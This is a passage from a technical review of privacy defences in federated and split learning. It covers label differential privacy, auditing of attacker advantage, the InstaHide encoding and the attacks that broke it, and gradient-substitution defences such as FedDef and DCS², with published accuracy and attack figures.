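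Suppose the prior for three classes is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ε = 1. The probability of keeping the true label is 0.60 if the party uses only the most likely class, 0.66 if it uses the top two, and 0.58 if it uses all three, as in plain randomised response. The party therefore drops the third class. The guarantee still holds because the party chooses the number of classes, k, without using the true label. Ghazi and colleagues also proved that, if the prior is correct, no other method with the same ε keeps the true label more often.

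However, if the prior is very confident, the output label may give the model no new information. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, for example, the best choice is k = 1, so the party always outputs the top class.

If no prior is available, the party can build one in stages. It splits the data in two, applies plain randomised response to the first half and trains a model on the result. That model's predictions serve as the prior for the second half, and the party then trains a new model on both halves. Since each label is randomised only once, the total privacy loss stays at ε.

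### Accuracy and later methods

Keeping the true label as often as possible does not necessarily produce the best model. A single label can carry little information when there are many classes. With 100 classes and ε = 3, the true label is kept only 17% of the time. *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each label with a random list of K zeros and ones, where K is the number of classes. The entry for the true class is 1 with probability e^(ε/2) / (1 + e^(ε/2)), and every other entry is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1, these probabilities are 62% and 38%, regardless of the number of classes.

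Changing the true label affects the probabilities of only two entries, each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the whole list satisfies the guarantee at ε. The model learns to predict each entry separately and outputs the class with the highest prediction.

The table gives test accuracy for the three methods, all using the same type of network. Without protection, this type of network reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100.

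| Dataset | ε | Plain randomised response | With prior, two stages | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 89.9% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 21.0% | 28.7% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 46.3% | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 68.3% | 70.6% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 73.6% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

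The prior helps by two to eight percentage points when the noise is heavy, and hardly at all when it is light. The random lists help far more on CIFAR-100, which fits the theory. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) also concludes that plain randomised response gets sharply worse as the number of classes grows.

In 2021, Ghazi and colleagues reported about 20 percentage points more accuracy on CIFAR-10 from protecting only labels than from DP-SGD, the standard training method that protects features and labels together by adding noise to gradients. The gap has since shrunk. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD at ε = 1, only a few points below plain randomised response. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and the DP-SGD guarantee allows a small probability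 of failure. But a party that would accept 60% accuracy to keep labels private might be able to keep features private too by giving up only a few more points.

The prior can also reduce accuracy when some classes are rare. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) uses a version of CIFAR-10 with six large classes of 4,500 to 5,000 training images and four small ones of 1,000 to 1,500. At ε = 2, Randomised Response with Prior reached 73.2% overall accuracy, against 78.7% for plain randomised response. Its mean per-class accuracy was 50.1%, against 76.0%.

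Their version used each class's share of the dataset as the prior for every image. The formula then gives about 0.51 for keeping only the six large classes and 0.45 for keeping all ten, so the method drops the four small classes and the model never sees their labels. Ghazi and colleagues' prior differs from image to image, so the result does not carry over directly to their two-stage method. The problem is still a concern for medical data, where the rare class is often the disease. Liu and Ding's own method, which treats common and rare classes differently, largely avoided the problem but did no better than plain randomised response on the class average (74.0%).

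### Flipping gradients in split learning

*Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) brought the guarantee to the vertical setting. For each example with two possible labels, the active party computes the gradient that each label would produce and sends the wrong one with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), which amounts to randomised response. In a second version, it moves the true gradient along the line between the two by a random distance drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak). The active party must train its own part of the network with the same kind of noise, because otherwise later gradients would depend on the true labels. If an example comes up again, the party reuses the random number it recorded the first time.

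They tested both versions on advert-click records from the company Criteo. The strongest attacker knew the active party's part of the network, so it could compute both possible gradients and choose whichever was closer to the one it received. The results use AUC, the probability that a model or attack ranks a random click above a random non-click. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

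| ε | Flipped gradients: attack AUC | Flipped gradients: model AUC | Laplace noise: attack AUC | Laplace noise: model AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.604 | 0.524 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.779 | 0.997 | 0.778 |

With two classes at ε = 1, a label stays unchanged 73.1% of the time, which matches the attack's success rate against flipped gradients. Laplace noise gave a better model than flipping at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 and leaked slightly less. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because Laplace noise averages to zero, whereas flipping pulls the average gradient towards the wrong label.

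Testing with only weaker attacks could overstate the protection. On a second set of click records, with flipped gradients at ε = 1, two attacks that did not use the active party's network scored about 0.48, which looks like perfect protection, but the stronger attack scored 0.78.

Newer work sometimes leaves the labels unchanged. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) instead adds noise to the gradients after the parties have combined them, and its guarantee covers the party that holds the labels in the same way as the other parties.

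### Attack accuracy and attacker advantage

Attackers often recover many labels even when the defence has a formal guarantee. In Tan and colleagues' tests, model completion did so against randomised response. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* that such results do not contradict the guarantee, because it does not limit an attacker's accuracy.

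The simplest attack is to run the finished model on the training examples and take its predictions as the labels. Against a model trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 with a prior from outside data, this attack recovered 86.9% of the training labels. The same model classified 87.6% of new images correctly. Since the attack did no better on training images than the model did on new ones, its accuracy came from the model's general ability to recognise the classes rather than from leaked labels.

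Wu and colleagues proved that no value of ε above zero can keep attack accuracy below 100% for every dataset. Their proof uses a case in which the features fully determine the label. For example, 10,000 customers might have identical features and all have bought the product. At ε = 0.1, each label has only a 52.5% chance of staying the same, but about 5,250 of the 10,000 labels will still be "bought", and a majority for the wrong label is extremely unlikely. The attacker learns this pattern and labels all 10,000 customers correctly, even though changing any one customer's label would have made almost no difference to what the attacker learned.

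They therefore compare the attacker with the Bayes classifier, the best possible way to predict a label from features alone. The attacker's advantage is its accuracy minus that of the Bayes classifier, and label differential privacy does limit this:

advantage ≤ 1 − 2 / (1 + e^ε)

To see why, suppose the party had trained on a made-up label for one customer. Nothing it sent would then depend on that customer's true label, so the attacker could not beat the Bayes classifier. Training on the true label instead can raise the attacker's chance of success by no more than the amount on the right.

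That limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 90 at ε = 3. So at the values of ε where the models in the table above become accurate, the guarantee barely limits the worst case.

On a sample of a million Criteo records, about 97% of them non-clicks, Wu and colleagues measured much smaller advantages. They weighted the score so that finding a click counted for more. At ε = 8 the advantage was only slightly above zero, and at ε = 2 or less it was negative, although the attacker still got about 97% of labels right by almost always answering "no click". At those settings, however, none of the private models predicted clicks better than a constant guess, so the attacker had little to exploit.

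In vertical federated learning, the Bayes classifier is a disputable baseline because it represents an attacker who already knows how features relate to labels. A passive party with no labels may not know this, and joint training may give it a predictor it could not have built alone. The definition does not count this as leakage, but the customers whose labels the party predicts may still object to it. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, hold that inference from general patterns is not a privacy violation.

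They do accept that the guarantee is inadequate when the attacker starts without the features. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who cannot see an image guesses its label correctly 10% of the time, but one who reconstructs the image can guess correctly more than 80% of the time. Label differential privacy does nothing to stop the reconstruction, while full differential privacy limits the gain in accuracy.

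### Measuring the advantage

The worst-case limit ignores how predictable the labels are. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, worked out the exact advantage for randomised response with two classes. Let η be the probability, judging from the features alone, that a customer's label is 1, and let π = 1 / (1 + e^ε) be the probability of a flip. For that customer, the best attacker gains

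min(η, 1 − η) − π

if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. The first term is the attacker's chance of being wrong without the flipped label and the second is its chance of being wrong if it trusts that label, so the label is useful only when it is the more reliable of the two. At ε = 1, π is 0.27. A customer with η = 0.5 loses 23 percentage points of protection, one with η = 0.3 loses 3, and one with η = 0.1 loses nothing. On one of their datasets, the average advantage at ε = 1 was 0.00095, far below the worst-case limit of 0.46.

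An average like this can miss a real change in what the attacker believes. If η = 0.1 and the flipped label is 1, the probability that the customer's label is 1 rises from 10% to 23%. The attacker's best guess is still 0, so the first measure shows no gain. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore added a second, multiplicative measure, the change in the log-odds. Under randomised response, the log-odds always rise or fall by ε.

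They used both measures to compare randomised response with aggregation, in which the party puts customers into random groups and reveals only the share of positive labels in each. The average advantage is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. But if everyone in a group has the same label, the share reveals every label with certainty, and the multiplicative measure is infinite. Such groups are common when one label is rare. If 3% of people click, about 78% of groups of eight contain no clicks.

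Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the methods on Higgs, a balanced physics dataset, and KDD12, a very unbalanced set of click records. They estimated η with a classifier trained on unprotected labels, then plotted each method's model AUC against the attacker's advantage. By the additive measure, randomised response and aggregation offered similar trade-offs. By the multiplicative measure, randomised response did best of all the methods tested, which included aggregation with added noise. The researchers excluded the most extreme 2% of cases from this comparison because aggregation can produce infinite values. Although aggregation never publishes an individual label, in these tests it gave no better protection than randomised response at the same AUC.

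Their measures assume that the attacker has no side information about individual customers and that the party uses the data only once. They also treat both labels alike, although exposing a click usually reveals more about a person than exposing a non-click.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) adds that the 2024 method works only for simple mechanisms whose output probabilities are known, and does not estimate ε. Its own audit starts after training. For each example, a coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the real training label or a substitute drawn from another model's predictions, and the attacker guesses which it is. Random guessing is right half the time, so any success beyond that gives a lower bound on ε.

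For randomised response on artificial data, the bound came close to the true value between ε = 1 and ε = 4. For four more elaborate methods on CIFAR-10, the audit measured 0.43 to 0.90 where the guarantee was ε = 1, and 1.86 to 2.22 where it was ε = 10. With no protection, it measured only 2.13 to 2.53, so a low reading is weak evidence of safety. Kalemaj and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their attacker seeing only the finished model. An observer in federated learning also sees the gradients from every round.

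## Blended images and labels in MixUp and InstaHide

Randomised response hides labels but leaves the images exposed to gradient inversion. A party can try to protect both by blending each training image and its label with others, so that an attacker who inverts the gradient recovers only a blend. MixUp does this with a weighted average. InstaHide does the same, then scrambles the signs of the pixels.

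### Blending with MixUp

Suppose a party blends a dog photograph with a cat photograph pixel by pixel, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and pixel values centred on zero. If a pixel is 0.5 in the dog photograph and −0.1 in the cat photograph, the blended pixel is 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · (−0.1) = 0.32. The labels blend in the same way. With the classes dog, cat, horse and truck, the labels (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) become (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). In every training pass, the party blends each image with a new selection of images, using new weights.

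MixUp was originally designed to make models more accurate on new images, so it was attractive as a low-overhead defence. It also disrupts the sign rule. If the model predicts 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 for the blend, the score gradient is 0.05, −0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. The rule picks "cat", although the dog has more weight in the blend.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *InstaHide* that an attacker can work out which public images were blended with a private one by testing the public images one at a time. The attacker multiplies the blend by a public image, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. The total is clearly positive for an image in the blend, but close to zero for an unrelated image because the positive and negative products roughly cancel. If a party blends a private image with three images from a public collection of 10,000, there are about 167 billion possible sets of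 partners, but the attacker needs only 10,000 comparisons to identify the three and can then subtract them.

The attacker can use the same comparison to tell whether two blends share a private image. If they do, the attacker can average them, and the shared image becomes clearer as the other images cancel out. The researchers knew of no attack on a party that blends each image only once, and only with other private images, but blending this way reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20%.

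### Random sign flips in InstaHide

InstaHide blends k images, usually four to six, and then flips the sign of each pixel with probability one half. The party draws new partner images, weights and sign flips for every encoding. In the published experiments, no image had a weight above 0.65. The inside-dataset version uses only the party's own images. The cross-dataset version blends two private images with k − 2 public ones and ignores the public images' labels.

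The simple comparison fails after the flips because the products cancel whether or not an image is in the blend. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, so there are 2^3072 possible flip patterns. Guessing the public partners instead would mean trying about 10^14 pairs if k is four and the public collection is ImageNet. Huang, Song and colleagues conjectured that an attacker could not even tell which encodings came from the same image. In statistical tests, they found little difference between the encodings of different images.

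The encodings look like noise to a person, but a network can learn from them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.4% with the inside-dataset version at k = 4, and to about 90% with the cross-dataset version at k = 6. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 72.6% when the party also encoded each test image, and to 1.4% without that step.

### How repeated encodings gave the images away

InstaHide's designers published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images with k = 6. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour.

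The sign flips gave no protection because they randomise whether a pixel is positive or negative but leave its size unchanged. An attacker can take absolute values, which turns both 0.32 and −0.32 into 0.32. This loses some information about the blend, but enough remains to link encodings of the same image.

To find those links, Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network on encodings they had made from other images, so that it could predict whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time. A second network, which compared an encoding with four others believed to share an image, was right 96% of the time. So the conjecture was wrong, even though the designers' statistical tests had found nothing.

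Each challenge image appeared in about 100 encodings, mixed with different images each time. Once the attackers had grouped the encodings, they could treat these other images as random noise around a constant picture. They could also read the weights of the two private images from a blended label such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). They could then look for the set of 100 images that best fit all 5,000 encodings together.

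According to Carlini and colleagues, blending more images would not have helped. The more public images each encoding contains, the more their sum resembles ordinary random noise, which is easier to average out.

Using each encoding only once is not clearly safe either. A second attack targeted single encodings of CIFAR-10 images with k = 4, and the attacker knew the 9,900 public images. The attacker trained a network to guess the missing signs, then subtracted the public images most similar to the result. This identified all three public partners in 69% of cases, and in those cases it recovered the private image almost perfectly. Huang, Song and colleagues had tried a similar attack with k = 6 and partners from ImageNet, but their network corrected only half of the flipped signs. The attack's success therefore seems to depend on how much the attacker knows about the images and how many the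 party blends.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang, Song and colleagues replied that the main attack becomes very slow on large datasets, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images. They also objected that the challenge tested InstaHide in its most vulnerable use, because it released the encodings themselves. In federated learning, an attacker sees only gradients computed from the encodings and would first have to reconstruct the encodings from them.

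The second point is fair, but it leaves InstaHide without its original security argument. The argument was that if the encodings were safe even when an attacker had all of them, the gradients computed from them must be safe too. Once the encodings proved unsafe, the only remaining protection was the difficulty of gradient inversion. Huang, Song and colleagues had tested that protection only against Zhu and colleagues' early attack, which failed against InstaHide.

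### The 2021 evaluation on gradients

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested InstaHide against the stronger attack by Geiping and colleagues. The paper's five authors included all four of InstaHide's designers. They first checked whether the attack was as strong as it seemed, and found that it relied on two generous assumptions.

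Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, rescales the numbers inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch. The attack's code gave the attacker these statistics for the private batch, although parties do not need to share them. Huang, Gupta and colleagues instead gave the attacker only the averages over the whole training set. Using these averages directly produced poor reconstructions. A better attack calculated the statistics from its own guessed images and penalised guesses whose statistics were far from the averages. With this method, reconstructions of a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable.

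The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the labels. When the attack had to recover the labels along with the images, the quality of a 16-image reconstruction dropped. Repeated labels, which are common with only ten classes, made recovery harder, though Chen and Vikalo's later method has reduced this difficulty.

For the main test of defences, the researchers restored both of the attacker's advantages. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 images. They compared MixUp, inside-dataset InstaHide and gradient pruning, which sets the gradient's smallest entries to zero. Against the two blending methods, the attacker first reconstructed the blends from the gradients of 20 training passes, then separated them with Carlini and colleagues' method. The researchers also told the attacker which images were in each blend and their weights.

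The table shows LPIPS, for which higher values mean better privacy. The last column gives the score of the most successful reconstruction.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Average LPIPS, batch of 1 | Average LPIPS, batch of 32 | Lowest LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
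| MixUp, k = 4 | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MixUp, k = 6 | 90.4% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, k = 6 | 88.2% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pruning 90% and MixUp, k = 4 | 91.4% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Pruning 90% and InstaHide, k = 4 | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

MixUp reduced accuracy only slightly but left the images highly recognisable. Zhu and colleagues had suggested pruning 70% of the gradient, but images were still recognisable after 90% was pruned, and the researchers concluded that pruning alone might need to remove 99.9%. InstaHide did better, although outlines were still faintly visible in batches of 32. Only InstaHide combined with 90% pruning made the images almost unrecognisable, but this combination reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

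InstaHide with k = 4 was a sufficient defence on its own for batches of 32 when the attacker knew the labels but not the batch statistics, though it reduced accuracy by about three points.

The paper suggests two reasons why InstaHide protects gradients better than MixUp. Blending k images acts much like making the batch k times larger, which makes inversion harder for both methods. InstaHide's sign flips also stop neighbouring pixels from having similar values. This weakens the total variation prior, which attackers use to favour natural-looking images. The researchers applied the prior to absolute values instead, but it was less effective there. The flips therefore seem to make gradient inversion harder, although they did not protect the published encodings.

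Huang, Gupta and colleagues also estimated the cost of recovering one image. Without a defence, or with pruning alone, attacking one batch took about 0.25 hours on a single graphics processor. With InstaHide, the attacker has to reconstruct encodings from 50 training passes and group them before it can recover anything:

| Images held by the party | Estimated processor hours with InstaHide |
|---|---|
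| 5,000 | 934 |
| 50,000 | 46,579 |
| 500,000 | 4,215,524 |

The last figure equals nearly five centuries of computing on one processor, but that would recover the whole dataset, not just one image. For 5,000 images, the attack averages about 11 minutes per image, and an attacker can divide much of the work among many processors. A faster method would also lower the estimate.

In 2021, Huang, Gupta and colleagues concluded that parties could stop the best attacks of the day with a minor loss of accuracy. They recommended keeping batch statistics private, using batches of at least 32 and combining defences. But their main comparison covered only one attack on small images, and they could not include the method from *See through Gradients* because its code was not available. Later attacks have recovered images from pruned gradients.

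### The case against encodings

Carlini and colleagues had already argued that such conclusions are weak, because the failure of known attacks does not show that an encoding is private. They supported this argument with proofs about what any useful encoding must reveal.

Suppose the same encodings can train models for many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a person or was taken outdoors. If each model answers its question from an encoding with 60% accuracy, then over 1,000 questions the answers will match the original image about 600 times on average, but an unrelated image only about 500 times. An attacker with two candidate images can therefore often tell which one is in the encoding, using the same information that makes the encodings useful for training.

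An encoding made for a single task can avoid this problem, for instance by replacing each image with its label. But Carlini and colleagues proved that a single-task encoding that hides the image well must contain enough information to build an almost perfect classifier. For most real tasks, nobody knows how to build such a classifier.

These proofs concern telling two images apart, which is much easier than reconstructing one. A more general theorem covers any encoding of a whole dataset, but it guarantees the attacker an advantage of only about 0.33 divided by the number of examples. For 10,000 examples that is about 0.003 percentage points, so the theorem rules out cryptographic secrecy but not differential privacy. The proofs do not show that every encoding fails as badly as InstaHide did.

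The paper calls for designers to make "precise and *falsifiable* privacy claims". Randomised response meets this standard because anyone can check its flipping probabilities against ε. InstaHide's designers published a challenge inviting attacks, but never defined how much an attacker should be able to learn.

### Recovering a blended label from one gradient

In the 2021 evaluation, the researchers gave the attacker the blending weights but noted that a real attacker would not have them. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, showed that an attacker can sometimes calculate these weights from the gradient of a single input.

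Suppose the model predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the blend with the label (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The score gradient is then −0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1. If the previous layer outputs (1, 2), the four rows of the last layer's weight gradient are

(−0.5, −1.0), (0.2, 0.4), (0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.2)

Every row is a multiple of the same pair, (1, 2). The attacker does not know the multiples, but it knows their ratios, so it has to find only one number, the scale λ that turns the first row back into (1, 2). For each guess it can do the following:

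1. It multiplies the first row by λ to get a candidate output of the previous layer.
2. It runs this output through the last layer, whose weights it knows, to get predicted probabilities.
3. It subtracts the score gradient implied by λ from those probabilities, which leaves a candidate label.

The correct guess, λ = −2, gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). If the attacker guesses −4 and the last layer has no bias, the candidate label is about (0.37, 0.64, 0.02, −0.02). Every guess gives a label that adds up to 1, so the attacker can't use the sum to choose between them. For a blend of two images, the attacker looks for the label whose entries outside the top two are all equal. The same method works for label smoothing, a common technique that takes a little weight from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others, but the attacker looks for equal entries outside the top one.

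Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of label on several image datasets and networks. The method recovered more than 95% of labels in most tests. Its lowest rate was 88.3%, with blended labels and an untrained network. Knowing the label also improved image reconstruction. On blended CIFAR-10 images and a trained network, cosine-distance inversion reached 15.5 decibels with a label from the sign rule and 24.7 decibels with the recovered label, about the same as with the true label.

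The method has four conditions:

- The gradient must come from a single input, because averaging over a batch mixes the rows.
- The model must use the cross-entropy loss.
- The gradient must be accurate. For smoothed labels, recovery stayed at 100% with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 but fell to 45% at 0.1.
- The attacker must know what kind of soft label the party uses. Without this, many values of λ can give a plausible label.

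A party that averages its gradients over ordinary batches is therefore safe from this calculation. But soft labels alone do not protect a batch of one example, and InstaHide's sign flips do not change the label.

### Batches with identical labels

A party can also choose which examples to batch together, leaving every image and label unchanged. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, 2022) proposes filling each batch with examples of one class so that their gradients overlap.

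Their reasoning starts from a network with one fully connected layer. An untrained model with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01. If a batch contains two images, x₁ and x₂, from different classes, the weight gradient for the first image's class is −0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the bias gradient is −0.98, before division by batch size. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about 1.01x₁ − 0.01x₂, which is almost exactly the first image. The same division for the other class recovers the second image.

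If both images belong to the same class, the weight gradient for that class is −0.99x₁ − 0.99x₂ and the bias gradient is −1.98. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the average of the two images, so the attacker gets a blend, as with MixUp, even though the party trained on real images with true labels.

Eloul and colleagues tested three inversion attacks on MNIST and on a set of face photographs. With a single layer and batches of four or six digits, the attacks rarely recovered anything visible when all the labels were the same. Replacing cross-entropy with a squared-error loss had a similar effect. Both changes also made the attacks less successful on LeNet, a small convolutional network.

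Eloul and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from using identical labels, but they tested this only on MNIST and plotted the results without giving percentages. A batch from one class would normally pull the model towards that class. They explain that the server averages updates from many parties before it changes the model, so the combined update still covers a mix of classes. That may not hold if only a few parties take part in each round, or if a party takes many training steps before sending an update.

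*Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, the later version of the work, warns that wide convolutional networks, such as a ResNet with 64 to 128 channels, are more vulnerable because their other layers provide enough information to reconstruct the images.

The method also exposes every label. When all the examples in a batch have the same label, the averaged score gradient is negative only for that class, so the sign rule reveals the label of the whole batch. A hospital that trains on one diagnosis at a time could therefore disclose more than it would with mixed batches. If each class is a person, as in the face dataset, the average of several photographs of that person may still be recognisable.

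## Altered training batches that imitate the real gradient

A batch with identical labels protects an image only by averaging it with other real images of the same class. A party can instead search for synthetic data that looks unlike its private data but has almost the same gradient, and train on that. The server can still use the gradient to train the shared model, but an attacker who inverts it should recover the synthetic data.

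The search is gradient inversion in the hands of the defender, with an added reward for staying away from the private data:

minimise over x*: D(∇L(x*, y), ∇L(x, y)) − β · d(x*, x)

Here x is the private data, y its label and x* the substitute. D is the distance between the two gradients, and d measures how different the two inputs look. If β is 0, only the gradients have to match, so the private data itself is a perfect solution. A larger β makes the substitute look less like the private data, but training on its gradient then produces a less accurate model.

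A different input with the same gradient does not always exist. Suppose two examples have the values 2 and 4 for some feature, and each contributes half its value to a neuron's weight gradient. The total is 3, which the values 1 and 5 would also give. But if the batch holds a single example and the first layer is fully connected, the gradient determines that example exactly. Convolutional layers allow more alternatives because they add up contributions from every position in an image. In practice, the party has to accept a near match.

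### Replacing traffic records and their labels

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FedDef*, applied the idea to intrusion detection, in which several organisations train a model to recognise malicious network traffic. Someone who recovers their records can learn what normal traffic looks like and disguise an attack to match. FedDef replaces both the record and its label at every training step:

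1. The party computes the real gradient, g.
2. It fills a pseudo record x′ and a pseudo label y′ with random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. It adjusts both for about 40 steps to reduce the objective below.
4. It trains on the pseudo pair and sends the resulting update.

The objective is

max(0, δ − ‖x′ − x‖) + |y′_min − y′_c| + α · max(0, ‖g′ − g‖ − t)

where g′ is the gradient of the pseudo pair. The record term penalises a pseudo record closer than δ to the real one. In the label term, y′_c is the entry for the true class and y′_min is the lowest entry, so the penalty disappears when the true class has the lowest weight. The gradient term penalises any mismatch beyond the tolerance t, and α sets how much that matters compared with privacy. The default values are δ = 1, t = 0 and α = 1.

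With 41 features, a random starting record will usually be more than 1 away from the real one. The record term therefore has no effect at first, and only later keeps the search from getting too close to the real record.

In the experiments, ten parties trained a small fully connected network on four traffic datasets. The attacker saw the gradient of a single record on an untrained model.

| Dataset | Classes | Model accuracy without and with FedDef | Labels recovered without FedDef | Labels recovered with FedDef |
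|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 23 | 99.6%, 98.7% | 100% | 1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 | 74.6%, 72.0% | 100% | 6% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2 | 98.2%, 97.1% | 100% | 92% |
| Mirai | 2 | 92.3%, 92.2% | 100% | 97% |

FedDef hid the labels when there were many classes but mostly failed when there were two. Its objective probably explains this. An untrained model with two classes gives each a probability of about 0.5, so the true label produces the score gradient (−0.5, 0.5). A pseudo label of (0.3, 0.7) would produce (0.2, −0.2), which points the opposite way, so the gradient term pushes the true class's entry back up. A compromise such as (0.51, 0.49) adds a penalty of only 0.02 in the label term, but the attacker still picks the right class. With 23 classes, a true class whose entry is close to the lowest still has many others above it.

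The low figures for the larger datasets also depend on the attacker picking the highest entry of the label it recovers. An attacker who knew the defence could look for the lowest instead.

Chen and colleagues scored the privacy of the records by the average error per feature, counting a wrong category as 1. Without a defence, the score was close to 0. FedDef raised it to between 0.6 and 0.7, while adding noise to the gradients raised it only to between 0.1 and 0.4 at similar model accuracy.

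They also tested whether recovered records helped an attacker avoid detection. The attacker trained a generator (a network that produces new examples resembling its training data) on 100 recovered records of normal traffic. With FedDef, none of the generated traffic got past Kitsune, a separate intrusion detector, but on CIC-IDS2017 it could still fool the jointly trained model. In another test, the attacker slightly altered recovered malicious records to make them look harmless. The jointly trained model caught 57–91% of these with FedDef and 0–46% without a defence.

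The paper offers a proof that the pseudo record differs from the real one:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ 2(‖ΔW‖ − ‖Δb‖) / (2M + ‖Δb‖)

ΔW and Δb are the differences between the pseudo and real gradients for the first layer's weights and biases, and M is an upper limit on the length of the bias gradient. If the gradients match perfectly, the right side is zero and the proof guarantees no privacy. Any guarantee depends on the mismatch that the defence is designed to remove. The proof also assumes that a record's feature vector has a length of at most 1, but a vector of 41 features scaled to between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 6.4.

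Running the search for longer also traded privacy for accuracy. On KDD99, going from 40 to 100 steps raised model accuracy from 98.7% to 99.2%, but the privacy score fell from about 0.78 to 0.6 and label recovery rose to 7%.

FedDef added about 35% to training time, far less than homomorphic encryption, which took about 150 times as long as FedDef. Chen and colleagues attribute the added time mainly to the repeated search. They also note that their generated attacks were lists of features rather than real network traffic.

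### Adding concealed samples to the batch

A party may have only a few images that need special protection, such as photographs of skin lesions that also show a tattoo. In *Concealing Sensitive Samples against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Wu, Hayat and colleagues (2024) describe DCS², a method that leaves such images in the batch and adds a made-up image, called a concealed sample, to obscure each one.

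The concealed sample x̃ starts as random noise or another image and keeps the label it started with. Over 1,000 steps, the party adjusts it to minimise

(1 − cos(g̃, g)) + exp(−λ₁ · ‖x̃ − x‖) + λ₂ · ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The cosine term is small when the concealed sample's gradient g̃ points the same way as the sensitive image's gradient g. The exponential term shrinks as the two images move apart, and λ₁ controls how quickly. The last term keeps the model's outputs f for the two images similar, and λ₂ sets its weight.

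The party then adds the gradients of the real and concealed samples. It computes the concealed sample's gradient partly with that sample's own label (weighted 0.7 in the main tests) and partly with the sensitive image's label (weighted 0.3). An attacker should recover a mixture of the two images because it can't separate their contributions.

Before sending the sum, the party checks whether it points against the real gradient, meaning that their dot product is negative. If it does, the party adds just enough of the real gradient to bring the dot product to zero. For example, if the real gradient is (2, 0) and the sum is (−1, 3), the dot product is −2. Adding half the real gradient gives (0, 3), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero. This projection is a weaker requirement than a close match to the real gradient. It prevents the update from undoing training on the real batch, but a small step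 along (0, 3) doesn't improve the model on that batch either.

Wu, Hayat and colleagues treated all of one party's images as sensitive and made one concealed sample for each. They used three attacks: the cosine-distance inversion by Geiping and colleagues; the generative attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, which searches only among images that a trained generator can produce; and the Imprint attack, in which a malicious server inserts a module into the model to capture individual examples. Lower PSNR and SSIM mean better privacy. Each cell gives the result without DCS², then with it.

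| Dataset and attack | Reconstruction quality | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on the protected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cosine inversion | PSNR 59.2, 7.8 | 87.2%, 87.0% | 87.0%, 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, cosine inversion | PSNR 20.4, 8.0 | 80.4%, 79.8% | 90.4%, 80.4% |
| CelebA faces, generative attack | PSNR 19.9, 8.2 | 93.8%, 94.3% | 100%, 100% |
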